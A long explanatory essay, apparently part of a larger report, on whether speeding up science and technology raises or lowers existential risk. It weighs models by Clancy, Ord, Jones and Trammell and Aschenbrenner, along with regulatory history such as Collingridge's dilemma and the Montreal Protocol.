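Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of the three reasons is that people who best predicted what others would say, and so perhaps understood the opposing arguments best, gave lower estimates of risk. Among experts, the fifth who predicted others' answers best put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1.1%, while the fifth who predicted them worst put it at 32%.

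Participants who were pessimistic about one danger also tended to be pessimistic about unrelated ones. The third most worried about AI put the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. AI does not make asteroid strikes more likely, so temperament probably affects the forecasts. Clancy finds it plausible that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, whereas people who are too optimistic score worse in forecasting tournaments.

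Past forecasts provide weaker evidence. In a 2014 study, experts estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges added up to 2.75 attacks and the low ends to 1.23, but only one attack apparently took place. This fits the low estimates better, though if the true expectation had been 2.75, there would still have been about a 24% chance of one attack or none. It is also weak evidence about the risk of a virus that could kill everyone, since such an attack would need abilities that nobody had in those years.

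### How much the distant future counts

The value of the future depends on how much people discount it, counting each later year for a little less than the one before. Clancy assumes that population stays constant and income grows by 1% a year. On those assumptions, the future is worth about 130 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.1%, which the US government's 2023 guidance recommended for the most distant effects of policy. At 0.2%, which another Open Philanthropy report used for the benefits of research, it is worth about 1,750 years.

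Under the experts' forecasts, the dangers of faster science outweigh its benefits at a rate of 0.2%, and at 1.1% the answer depends on the health model. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the benefits are greater at both rates, and in the realistic model the dangers would outweigh them only if the rate fell to about 0.05%.

Several commenters on Clancy's forum post objected to constant discount rates. At 1% a year, the welfare of a civilisation 10,000 years away counts for less than one part in a trillion trillion trillion. One commenter pointed out that, by this reasoning, people 10,000 years ago should have accepted our never existing in exchange for a slightly better meal. Another replied that nobody faced such a choice, and that discounting reflects how little anyone can foresee. That is a reasonable defence for most policies, but extinction is unusual because we can foresee that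 it would leave nobody alive in 10,000 years.

A constant rate also assumes that foresight worsens by the same proportion every year. The commenter who gave the meal example suggested a rate that falls over time. For example, if the rate were 1% for ten years, 0.1% for the next three hundred and 0.01% after that, the future would be worth about 7,000 years of present welfare, even if population and living standards never rose. That is far above the experts' thresholds but below the superforecasters'.

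Economists also discount the future because people will probably be richer then, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. A commenter quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's reply that this reason does not apply to extinction. Richer people have at least as much to lose if everyone dies.

Space settlement could raise the stakes much further. If the population grew ten-thousandfold, ten years with that population would be worth 100,000 years with today's. Clancy also notes that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could outweigh everything else. Another commenter replied that this reasoning treats value as proportional to the number of people, which many philosophers and most of the public would not accept.

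Much of this criticism is about how high the thresholds look, not how Clancy derived them. He applies his 2% rate only while past trends hold, and lets readers choose the value of what comes after. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, also published Hinge's *Evaluation 1 of "The Returns to Science"* (2024) and Lewis's *Evaluation 3* (2024), and Clancy replied (2024).

### Science and safety in parallel

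Clancy concludes that faster science is very probably good. If the experts are right about the danger, he sees an even chance that it will come whatever scientists do now, because the necessary discoveries already exist and AI will make them usable. He also sees an even chance that faster science would reduce the long-run danger by producing countermeasures sooner, an argument the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have developed for growth in general. Multiplying a quarter by these two halves gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

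Even a 6% chance of harm can outweigh the benefit if the loss is large enough. If the experts' extinction risk applies in those 6% of cases, and the year of science adds about 0.03 years of world welfare, the expected harm exceeds the benefit once the future is worth more than about 2,100 years of world welfare. Clancy declines to do this calculation because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. The calculation also leaves out the equally likely case in which the experts are right and faster science lowers the danger, where the gain could cancel the loss. The result depends on whether countermeasures would reduce the danger by as much as an earlier start would increase it.

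Making science better as well as faster helps only a little in the model. At a 2% yearly chance of upheaval, the dangerous period lasts about fifty years on average, so starting it a year early adds about 2% to people's exposure. To offset that, better science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by 2%. Clancy estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality by about 0.26%, so medicine would have to do almost eight times as well against engineered viruses. He thinks it might, because scientists respond quickly to new threats. After May 2020, for example, roughly 5% of new papers were about Covid-19.

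He advises speeding up science and reducing the dangers of new technology in parallel, without worrying much about how one affects the other. He compares this with climate policy, in which a government can cut taxes to help growth while subsidising clean energy. He makes an exception for fields where the danger is unusually obvious, such as gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities like spreading more easily.

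This supports targeted mitigation only if targeted measures exist and work. Clancy believes they do but did not study the question. One commenter on the forum post liked the policy in general but worried that a side effect can be larger than the main effect. The commenter also pointed out that the tournament's participants thought AI more dangerous than engineered pathogens.

### Whether the end comes sooner too

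Clancy's main model assumes that the present era ends at a time that does not depend on science. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) asks what happens without that assumption. If all kinds of progress moved ahead by one year and stayed ahead, people at every later date would be better off, because quality of life has generally improved over time.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well humanity is doing at each moment. Moving the curve a year to the left skips a year at today's level. If humanity still ends on the same date, it gains an extra year at the level reached by then, which is presumably much higher. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses the skipped year without gaining a later one.

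For example, suppose today's level is 1 and the final level is 10. If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year adds a year at the final level and removes one at today's level, for a gain of 10 and a loss of 1. If the end also comes a year earlier, there is no gain and the loss is still 1. If it comes half a year earlier, the gain is 5 and the loss is 1. Advancing progress by a year is therefore worthwhile unless it brings the end forward by more than 0.9 years.

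If knowledge advanced by a year, a fatal invention that comes at a certain stage of knowledge would arrive a year earlier, or possibly more if dangerous research sped up more than the rest. An asteroid would still arrive on the same date, unless people learned to deflect it. Ord says nobody knows enough about how progress affects the timing of these dangers, which undermines the case for advancing it. He suggests studying these effects, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

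Discounting can restore the case for progress, since it gives more weight to benefits that come soon than to an end that comes later. *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies* quotes Ord's objection that progress would then be good only because society neglects future losses, which he describes as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". The objection is weaker if people discount because they cannot foresee the future than if they care less about those who will live in it.

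### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk people should accept for higher incomes. Clancy describes a 2016 paper by Jones in which inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety. Growth does no harm in this model, but it competes with safety for inventors. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. A rich society therefore moves inventors towards safety and accepts slower growth. The rising share of research spending that goes to health fits this model, but it could have other causes, such as an ageing population.

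Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, applies similar reasoning to AI. In the simpler of its two models, which Markus' Academy (2023) summarised after a lecture by Jones, a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and that a year of life is at first worth six times a year's consumption. The planner should keep using the AI as long as the growth rate divided by that multiple is greater than the yearly risk. At the start, 10% divided by six is about 1.7%, so the AI is worth using. It stops being worth using when the multiple reaches ten. The table shows how soon that happens.

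| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the doubling before | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half the doubling before | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| A quarter of the doubling before | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

In the top row, people still want more even when they are very rich, so the planner accepts a one in three chance of killing everyone to make people 55 times richer if they survive. In the rows below it, people soon have most of what consumption can give them, so the planner stops within a few years. The decision also depends on the level of risk, and at a 2% yearly chance of extinction the planner would never start in any row.

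Longer lives can justify more risk than higher consumption, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does as people get more of it. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year can expect to live about a hundred more years. If AI halved that risk, they could expect two hundred, so someone who cared only about their own expected years would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death in exchange. Bostrom weighs a similar trade in a 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence. The reasoning leaves out people not yet born, who would never live if the gamble failed.

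Spending money on safety may be better than giving up the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) draws on another paper about how much to spend on reducing the existential risk from AI, and compares that risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output during the pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least as large, similar spending could be justified, provided that it lowers the risk.

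Clancy measures welfare as in the top row of the table and values a year of life at only twice a year's income, while Jones values it at six times. Using Jones's figure lowers the income gain in the example of the parent from 0.125% to about 0.04%, and the break-even danger from 0.19% to 0.15% a year. Even if extra income were worth nothing, the health gains would keep the break-even danger at 0.13%. But a field of research that raised incomes as much as all of science does, and did nothing for health, would break even at only about 0.02% a year. That is less than the 0.0385% that the experts' forecasts imply for engineered viruses, even before counting the loss of the future.

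## Work out whether going slower would lower the risk

Clancy's model counts the harm of entering a dangerous period a year early, but it keeps the period's end date fixed. If faster science also ended the period sooner, people might spend less time in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from this possibility in *Existential Risk and Growth* and conclude that people who want humanity to survive for a very long time should usually want technology as a whole to advance faster. They agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may lower risk more than any change in overall speed, but they set that option aside to study the effect of speed alone.

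### Moving faster along a fixed path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that the hazard rate h depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level includes dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as quick detection of new diseases. Cumulative risk, which sets the chance of surviving indefinitely at e^(−H), is then

H = ∫ h(A) dt

We can also add up the same total level by level instead of year by year. The time spent at each level depends on the speed of progress there, dA/dt, so

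H = ∫ h(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Speed enters the formula for the cumulative hazard, H, only as a divisor, so passing through every level of technology twice as fast halves H, however dangerous the levels are. Suppose humanity would need a century to reach safety and faced a 0.2% hazard of catastrophe each year until then. The chance of catastrophe along the way would be 18%. At double speed, reaching safety would take fifty years and the chance would be 9.5%.

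Faster progress can still look more dangerous to the people living through it. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.1% for the first half of that stretch and 0.3% for the second. After fifty years, the chance that catastrophe has happened is 4.9% in the slow world and 9.5% in the fast one. But the fast world is then safe, while the slow world still faces fifty years at the higher hazard, which raise its total risk to 18%. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology even when concern for the long term is not.

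This assumes that the hazard eventually falls fast enough to keep H finite. If it doesn't, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain sooner or later, with or without a temporary burst of speed. A lasting rise in speed can help even then. For example, take the slowly falling hazard considered earlier, 1% × 100/(100 + t). If faster technology squared the fraction, H would drop from infinity to 1 and the chance of indefinite survival would be 37%.

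### Why permanent stagnation ends in catastrophe

If technology stops permanently at a level that carries any hazard, the hazard rate stays constant and catastrophe is certain in the long run. The average wait is a thousand years at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and ten thousand years at 0.01%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear stand-offs and biological dangers again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

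The result depends on the assumption that technology alone determines the hazard. People can dismantle warheads or make peace without inventing anything, so a world with frozen technology might become safer. It might also become more dangerous. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post that takes up an argument by Lewis Anslow, gives the example of the movement against nuclear power, which delayed new plants while demand for energy kept growing, so people burned more coal.

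A commenter in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objected that if risk is low today and will rise to a high peak before it falls, stopping growth now might be better than going through the peak. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant took Ord's estimate of about a 19% chance of existential catastrophe from human causes within a century, and guessed that ending growth now would cut it to between 0.3% and 4%. A reply pointed out that most of Ord's figure comes from developments he expects later in the century. If today's risk is 1% a century, and most of that comes from existing weapons and an unstable climate, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

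If the risk were 0.8% a century, a halted world would have a 92% chance of lasting a thousand years. On Ord's estimate, a world that carries on has an 81% chance of surviving the next hundred years. A permanently halted world is still doomed eventually, but one that pauses temporarily need not be. At a risk of 1% a century, a ten-year pause would add 0.1 percentage points, which it would offset by lowering the danger ahead from 19% to 18.9%. If today's risk is 0.1% a year, the pause would have to lower the danger ahead to about 18.2%.

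If technology follows a fixed path, a ten-year pause does not by itself reduce the danger ahead, because the same technologies still arrive with the same hazards. Pausing helps only if people use the time to make those technologies safer.

### How wealth could buy safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect later technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic one, which is that richer people will give up more for safety. In their model, A is also the most that people could consume, and a planner chooses the share x of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is

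h = h₀ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

The exponent α measures how fast the hazard rises with technology if people give up nothing, and β measures how fast it falls as they give up consumption. In the paper's example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level instead, they consume half of what they could, so x falls to one half and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼, which halves it. When β > α, people can therefore always make themselves safer by forgoing the gains from new technology, without becoming poorer.

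While people are poor, the planner sacrifices nothing for safety and the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, their priorities shift as in Jones's 2016 model, and the planner eventually starts to make sacrifices for safety. From then on the hazard is proportional to C^(1−γ) ÷ v, where C is consumption, v is the value of the future, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before, and if γ is 2 it is worth half as much. When γ is above 1, v levels off while C keeps growing, so the hazard falls fast enough for H to be finite. When γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and nobody survives indefinitely. Economists call a hazard that rises and then falls in this way a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality would follow the same pattern as countries grew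 richer.

The planner doesn't have to care much about distant generations. In the numerical example, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year and γ is 1.5. The hazard starts in 1949, when the superpowers first became able to fight a nuclear war. The hazard reaches 0.1% a year today, peaks at about 0.16% around 2049 and then declines. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards, and jumping ten years ahead would add about 0.7 percentage points to that chance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

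In this example, the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve. A time of perils like this would last for centuries, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak.

Some evidence suggests that societies put more into safety as they grow richer. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy judges that models of this type seem consistent with the data, and reads the sharp rise in research on alternative energy as a possible shift towards safety. Spending aimed at existential risk is much smaller. Ord put it at about $100 million in 2020, or roughly $1 in every $700,000 of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of efforts that also help prevent smaller disasters.

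### Risks that come with each step

Going slower does not by itself lower transition risk. If humanity has to take ten risky steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is 9.6% whether the steps take a century or fifty years. Jones's models of AI and Bostrom's urn both work this way. Permanent stagnation would be the safest choice if this were the only kind of risk, since nobody would take the remaining steps.

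Speed matters again if going faster makes each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly hazard as proportional to the pace of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years the steps take, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). The total stays the same if ζ = 1 and doubles if ζ = 2, as if the risk of each step had risen from 1% to 2%.

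The table adds state risk to the ten steps, which take a century at the normal pace.

| Pace | Risk of each step | Total risk if the state hazard is 0.2% a year | Total risk if it is 0.02% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1% | 39% | 13% |
| Half | 0.5% | 36% | 9% |
| Normal | 1% | 26% | 11% |
| Double | 1% | 18% | 10% |
| Double | 2% | 26% | 19% |

With a state hazard of 0.2% a year, doubling the pace lowers the total risk substantially if the risk of each step stays at 1%, but the advantage disappears if haste raises that risk to about 2%. Halving the pace increases the total risk, even if it also halves the risk of each step. With a state hazard of 0.02% a year, going slower is better if it makes the steps safer. If the risk of each step rises in proportion to the pace, the safest pace is about 1.4 times normal at the higher state hazard and a little under half of normal at the lower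 one.

In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. A business blog post, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), quotes a further claim from that version, that the safest rate can be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately risky but remains positive as long as there is any state risk. The blogger takes this to mean that slowing down usually raises the total risk. That doesn't follow, because a positive safest rate means only that stopping for ever isn't the safest choice. Today's pace could still be above the safest rate, as it is in the last column of the table.

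Greater spending on safety can offset some of the danger of going faster. In the 2024 model, once people are already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk for the values of γ that macroeconomists usually find, even at some values of ζ above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result gives too much weight to protections that cover many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new diseases is one such protection, because it costs the same however many laboratories are at work, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

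### Safety that takes its own time

The argument for speed also assumes that safety keeps up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is now an index of policies and tools that improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, with x = 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over time, H, is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

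Slowing technology would give safety time to catch up where safety depends on something that better technology doesn't speed up, such as trust between rival states or treaties that take a decade to negotiate. This is close to Tanny's claim that knowledge grows faster than human maturity.

Going slower can also lower the risk if people use the extra time for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an example from AI. Operating a model of a given strength carries a state hazard, training a stronger one carries a step hazard, and safety knowledge reduces both. Gan uses the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that going at full speed to AI that outperforms top human experts would carry a 75% chance of losing control of it. The example then adds a twelve-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. The pause adds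 only 0.018 to cumulative risk, because the early models are not very dangerous. The knowledge gained cuts the later risk from 1.386 to 0.493, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 40%.

However, the 40% is an input. It is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a regime in which governments cap each company's risk, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match it. Nobody has measured that productivity. If the year of research produced no protection, the pause would raise the risk from 75% to about 76%. So on these numbers, an early pause could lower the risk a great deal and would at worst raise it slightly, leaving aside what rivals might do in the meantime.

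### A world without a single planner

Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected to Aschenbrenner's early draft because no single planner sets the world's safety policy. Governments and companies decide for themselves, and they often compete. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, explains that when one country pays for safer laboratories or better disease surveillance, every country benefits, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others.

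Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have also tried to measure how far policy is from the best available. They estimate that spending $400 billion well over a decade would lower the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. The 1.85% figure comes from Ord's educated guesses. If it is roughly right, the spending would save about eight million lives on average, at $50,000 each, even without counting future generations. American regulators routinely accept costs of millions of dollars to prevent one death, so a competent world planner would already have spent the money.

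Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this work and accept that their own results assume optimal policy. They reply that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the extra safety that wealth brings.

A rough calculation suggests that free-riding alone does not meet that condition. If governments count only a tenth of the value of the future when they choose how much to spend on safety, and the other numbers from the 2024 example stay the same, the hazard peaks around 2130 instead of 2049, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to about 10%. Faster growth still helps in this case, because governments still spend more on safety as they grow richer.

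Competition over speed is a bigger problem for the argument. If rivals skip tests to arrive first, the pace itself makes each step more dangerous, as in the last row of the table. One participant in the 2019 discussion made a similar distinction. They were unsure whether underinvestment in safety alone would overturn the paper's conclusion, but worried that competition between states could.

### Whether the danger ever passes

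The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there is a time of perils and complains that writers have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his work, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the idea but thinks the early draft was wrong to attribute risk to the production of consumer goods. He thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology, in which case the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. A rich society could make far fewer goods and still have people who know how to build a deadly virus.

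In the 2024 version of their model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner made the hazard rise directly with technology. This answers part of the criticism, though they believe it answers all of it. The hazard still falls only because β is greater than α, which means people can always spend enough on safety to offset new dangers. If β is no greater than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

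They use Shulman and Thornley's estimate to calculate that β is at least 87, which would make safety extremely cheap. But that figure applies to the first few hundred billion dollars of spending, when the easiest measures are still available, and they acknowledge that it can't show whether β stays constant. Thorstad can therefore still doubt that money will keep buying protection against later risks.

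If he is right and the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain eventually at any speed, but speed can change how long people have before it. A world that stops advancing at a hazard of 0.05% a year lasts two thousand years on average, while one that rushes on to a permanent hazard of 0.5% lasts two hundred. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life in this way. So the case for speed is strongest for people who believe the hazard will eventually fall far enough, and anyone who thinks catastrophe is inevitable has a reason to go slowly.

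### Dangers that nobody foresees

The physicist David Deutsch defends fast progress without relying on wealth. He argues that some dangers will always be unforeseen, and that people can meet them only with more knowledge, because nobody can prepare a specific defence against a danger nobody has imagined. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky to argue similarly that rich, technologically advanced countries don't need perfect foresight if they are adequately governed, because they can solve problems as they appear.

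Natural dangers fit the argument well but give little reason to hurry. Leigh notes that astronomers and seismologists have reduced the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes by getting better at detecting them. Yet Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, delaying every defence against natural dangers by a century would add at most about 0.01 percentage points of risk. A single research step with a 1% chance of catastrophe would add about ninety times as much risk.

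Some dangers from technology also support Deutsch's view. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, believing them to be safe. Chemists worked out in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. Without new knowledge of the atmosphere, nobody would have known what to restrict. But the damage built up over decades, which gave scientists time to find it. A mistake like the one made in the Castle Bravo test leaves no such time. If that explosion had been large enough to end civilisation, later knowledge would have been useless.

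Knowledge also has to reach people who will act on it. Many rich countries knew what they needed for a pandemic but had not bought it before Covid-19. Leigh points out that they still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020, although SARS, Ebola and several other outbreaks had warned governments about new diseases.

If, as Deutsch argues, nobody can predict what research will find, then nobody can be sure that it will find the defence before the danger. His reasoning is most convincing for knowledge that helps against many threats at once, such as how to design a vaccine within days of identifying a new virus. It gives much less support to faster work on making viruses more dangerous, because that work may itself create the emergency that later knowledge has to solve.

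## Check whether the dangers can be singled out in time

A ban on making viruses more dangerous would leave biologists free to look for vaccines through other research. Alokja's position is to act against specific threats and keep the benefits of everything else, which works only if every serious danger can be separated from useful work in this way. Four conditions must hold for each danger, and the table gives a test for each condition.

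| Condition | Test | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the danger early | Can experts explain how the harm would happen while few people use the technology? | The first warning is damage from a product already in wide use |
| People can separate the danger from the benefits | Can a rule stop the harmful use and leave most useful work alone? | The rule has to cover a whole field, or people evade it with small changes |
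| A countermeasure exists | Has anyone shown that it works at full scale? | The plan relies on something nobody has invented |
| Somebody can enforce it before serious harm | Can inspectors reach everyone who has to comply? | Cheap copies reach people nobody can identify |

If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding for some new threat, all four would hold only 41% of the time. Enforcement may fail for gene-editing kits, for example. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, noted in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that companies had begun to sell such kits for about $200 and enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to make new microbes at home. He saw only two broad choices: step in earlier, during research, or let the technology spread and hope for the best.

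### Collingridge's dilemma

It is hard to identify a technology's dangers early enough to control them easily. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and adds that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable.

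Parson compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and finds it real but often milder than it sounds. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. A new engine can surprise its inventors, for example, but doctors already know what exhaust does to lungs. Parson thinks that most successes in environmental regulation dealt with familiar harms, although the rules usually came late. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they made manufacturers cut emissions.

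Nuclear power looked much less promising, because nobody can work out every way a complicated reactor might fail. Regulators made up for this with backup systems and strict training at a few sites, and hardly anyone opposed tight control. Parson counts the result as a success. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was projected to cause no deaths, and Chernobyl about 4,000, nearly all from later cancers. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

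A good record is weaker evidence about very rare disasters, as Parson accepts. Heavy precautions can also harm people. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that regulation kept nuclear power too expensive to replace dirtier fuels, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from the resulting air pollution.

The worst delays in Parson's history came when scientists discovered a new kind of harm. Smog, acid rain and the build-up of pesticides in animals all came from products already in wide use. Manufacturers had money to spend on defending these products, and scientists still disagreed about the evidence, so it was hard to tell honest doubt from doubt raised to protect a product.

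The dangers of other technologies are hard to separate from their benefits because the harm depends on how people use them. A smartphone is dangerous when a driver uses it, but a ban on phones would also stop their harmless uses. The dangers of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology are even harder to single out because each field covers many kinds of work. Researchers easily got round clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research by changing their methods slightly. Tanny wants to stop funding AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, which would also end funding for a great deal of harmless work.

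Experiments that might themselves cause a catastrophe, such as collisions in a new particle accelerator, are easier to stop because only a few funders pay for them. But experts could not calculate those risks with any authority. Parson leaves open whether the decisions to go ahead were good risk management or lucky gambles.

### Whether to write the rules early

Lawyers disagree about how much to do before the facts are clear. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for doing less, because the ordinary law of fraud, negligence and property already covers most harms from new technology and judges can adapt it case by case. New statutes, on this view, tend to protect established companies and go out of date.

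Dickinson's main example is the American law against computer hacking. Congress passed it in 1986 to protect government systems and extended it ten years later to almost any computer on the internet. Once computers were common at work, prosecutors could treat a breach of an employer's usage policy as a crime. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, so correcting the mistake took 25 years from the extension, almost twice as long as it took to get from the first ozone warning to a treaty.

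Officials also have reasons to be too cautious. If the US drug regulator approves a harmful medicine, people blame it, but hardly anyone notices those who die because it delayed a good one. This is a real drawback of targeted mitigation. Still, ordinary law mostly works by making people pay for damage afterwards, which doesn't help if an error leaves no one alive to sue. Dickinson's history of printing presses, lifts and comic books contains no such error, so we can't learn from it how general law would cope with one.

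Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on detailed rules for AI but prepare to make them. Agencies would collect information from companies, test models, protect whistleblowers and hire experts now, because building that capacity takes years. Some duties could begin only when a model showed a particular ability. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows the trouble with fixed definitions. It would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

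Even a law with built-in reviews can be slow. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* criticises the European Union's AI Act for having its lists of banned and high-risk uses reviewed only once a year and its governance only every four years. The law names technological breakthroughs as a reason to revise it, but the European Commission may decide not to propose any changes. Shen (2026) argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that AI worsens the dilemma because developers change their systems quickly and outsiders can't easily see how the systems work.

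*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the timing mathematically. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology and may ignore the harm to others. People learn about the dangers both from the scaling and as time passes. The paper recommends a cap on scale that moves as information arrives, and proves that such caps give the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company might learn or want. In practice this favours starting small and expanding. But a small trial finds common side effects and could easily miss a failure that happens once in a million uses.

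For that reason, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends rules that change with experience as the default, but also recommends that regulators identify the extreme outcomes separately and plan for them in advance. Parson goes further and would accept controls on research itself while the danger is still uncertain, as long as officials could loosen them later. He admits that this would shift power from elected bodies to experts.

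### The Montreal Protocol and the backlog

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best-known success of acting against one specific danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned the gases in most aerosol sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. Two years later, governments agreed in the protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade, and they later strengthened it to a near-complete ban.

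Three of the four conditions held. Refrigerators could run on other gases, chemical companies could make those gases, and so few companies produced CFCs that governments could watch them. But nobody saw the danger early. Manufacturers had used CFCs for over forty years before the warning.

Thirteen years from warning to treaty would be quick enough if threats came rarely, but the more often they come, the more of them are uncontrolled at any one time. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of uncontrolled threats equals the rate at which threats arrive multiplied by the time needed to control each. In the same way, if ten customers arrive at a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop has five customers in it on average.

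The last column of the table supposes that each uncontrolled threat brings a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and that controlled ones bring none.

| New threats | Time to control each | Uncontrolled at any time | Chance of catastrophe in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade | 13 years | 1.3 | 12% |
| One a year | 13 years | 13 | 73% |
| One a year | 7 years | 7 | 50% |
| One a year | 1.3 years | 1.3 | 12% |

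If threats arrive ten times as often, people can keep the number of unresolved threats steady only by responding ten times as fast or by slowing the arrivals again. Gradual growth creates the same problem. If dangerous discoveries grew in step with the scientific literature, which doubles about every fourteen years, the response time would have to halve every fourteen years, from 13 years to six and a half and then to about three.

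Thirteen years is generous in one respect, because it covers only the time from the warning to the signing. Poorer countries had until 2010 to stop producing the gases. Counting from the first commercial use in about 1930 to the signing would give a response time of 57 years. If one new threat appeared each decade, an average of 5.7 would be uncontrolled at any time, and people would know about fewer than two of them.

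The example is also too pessimistic because each threat in it is handled separately. The Montreal Protocol now covers nearly a hundred chemicals, and adding one takes much less work than starting a new treaty. But the same few experts and diplomats may have to deal with every threat. If they could finish only one case every five years and a new one came every year, the backlog would reach 40 after fifty years and keep growing.

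### A century in a decade

AI could make threats arrive faster, but it could also speed up the response. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that the research effort of AI systems would grow about 25-fold a year. Once AI systems did about as much research as humans, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

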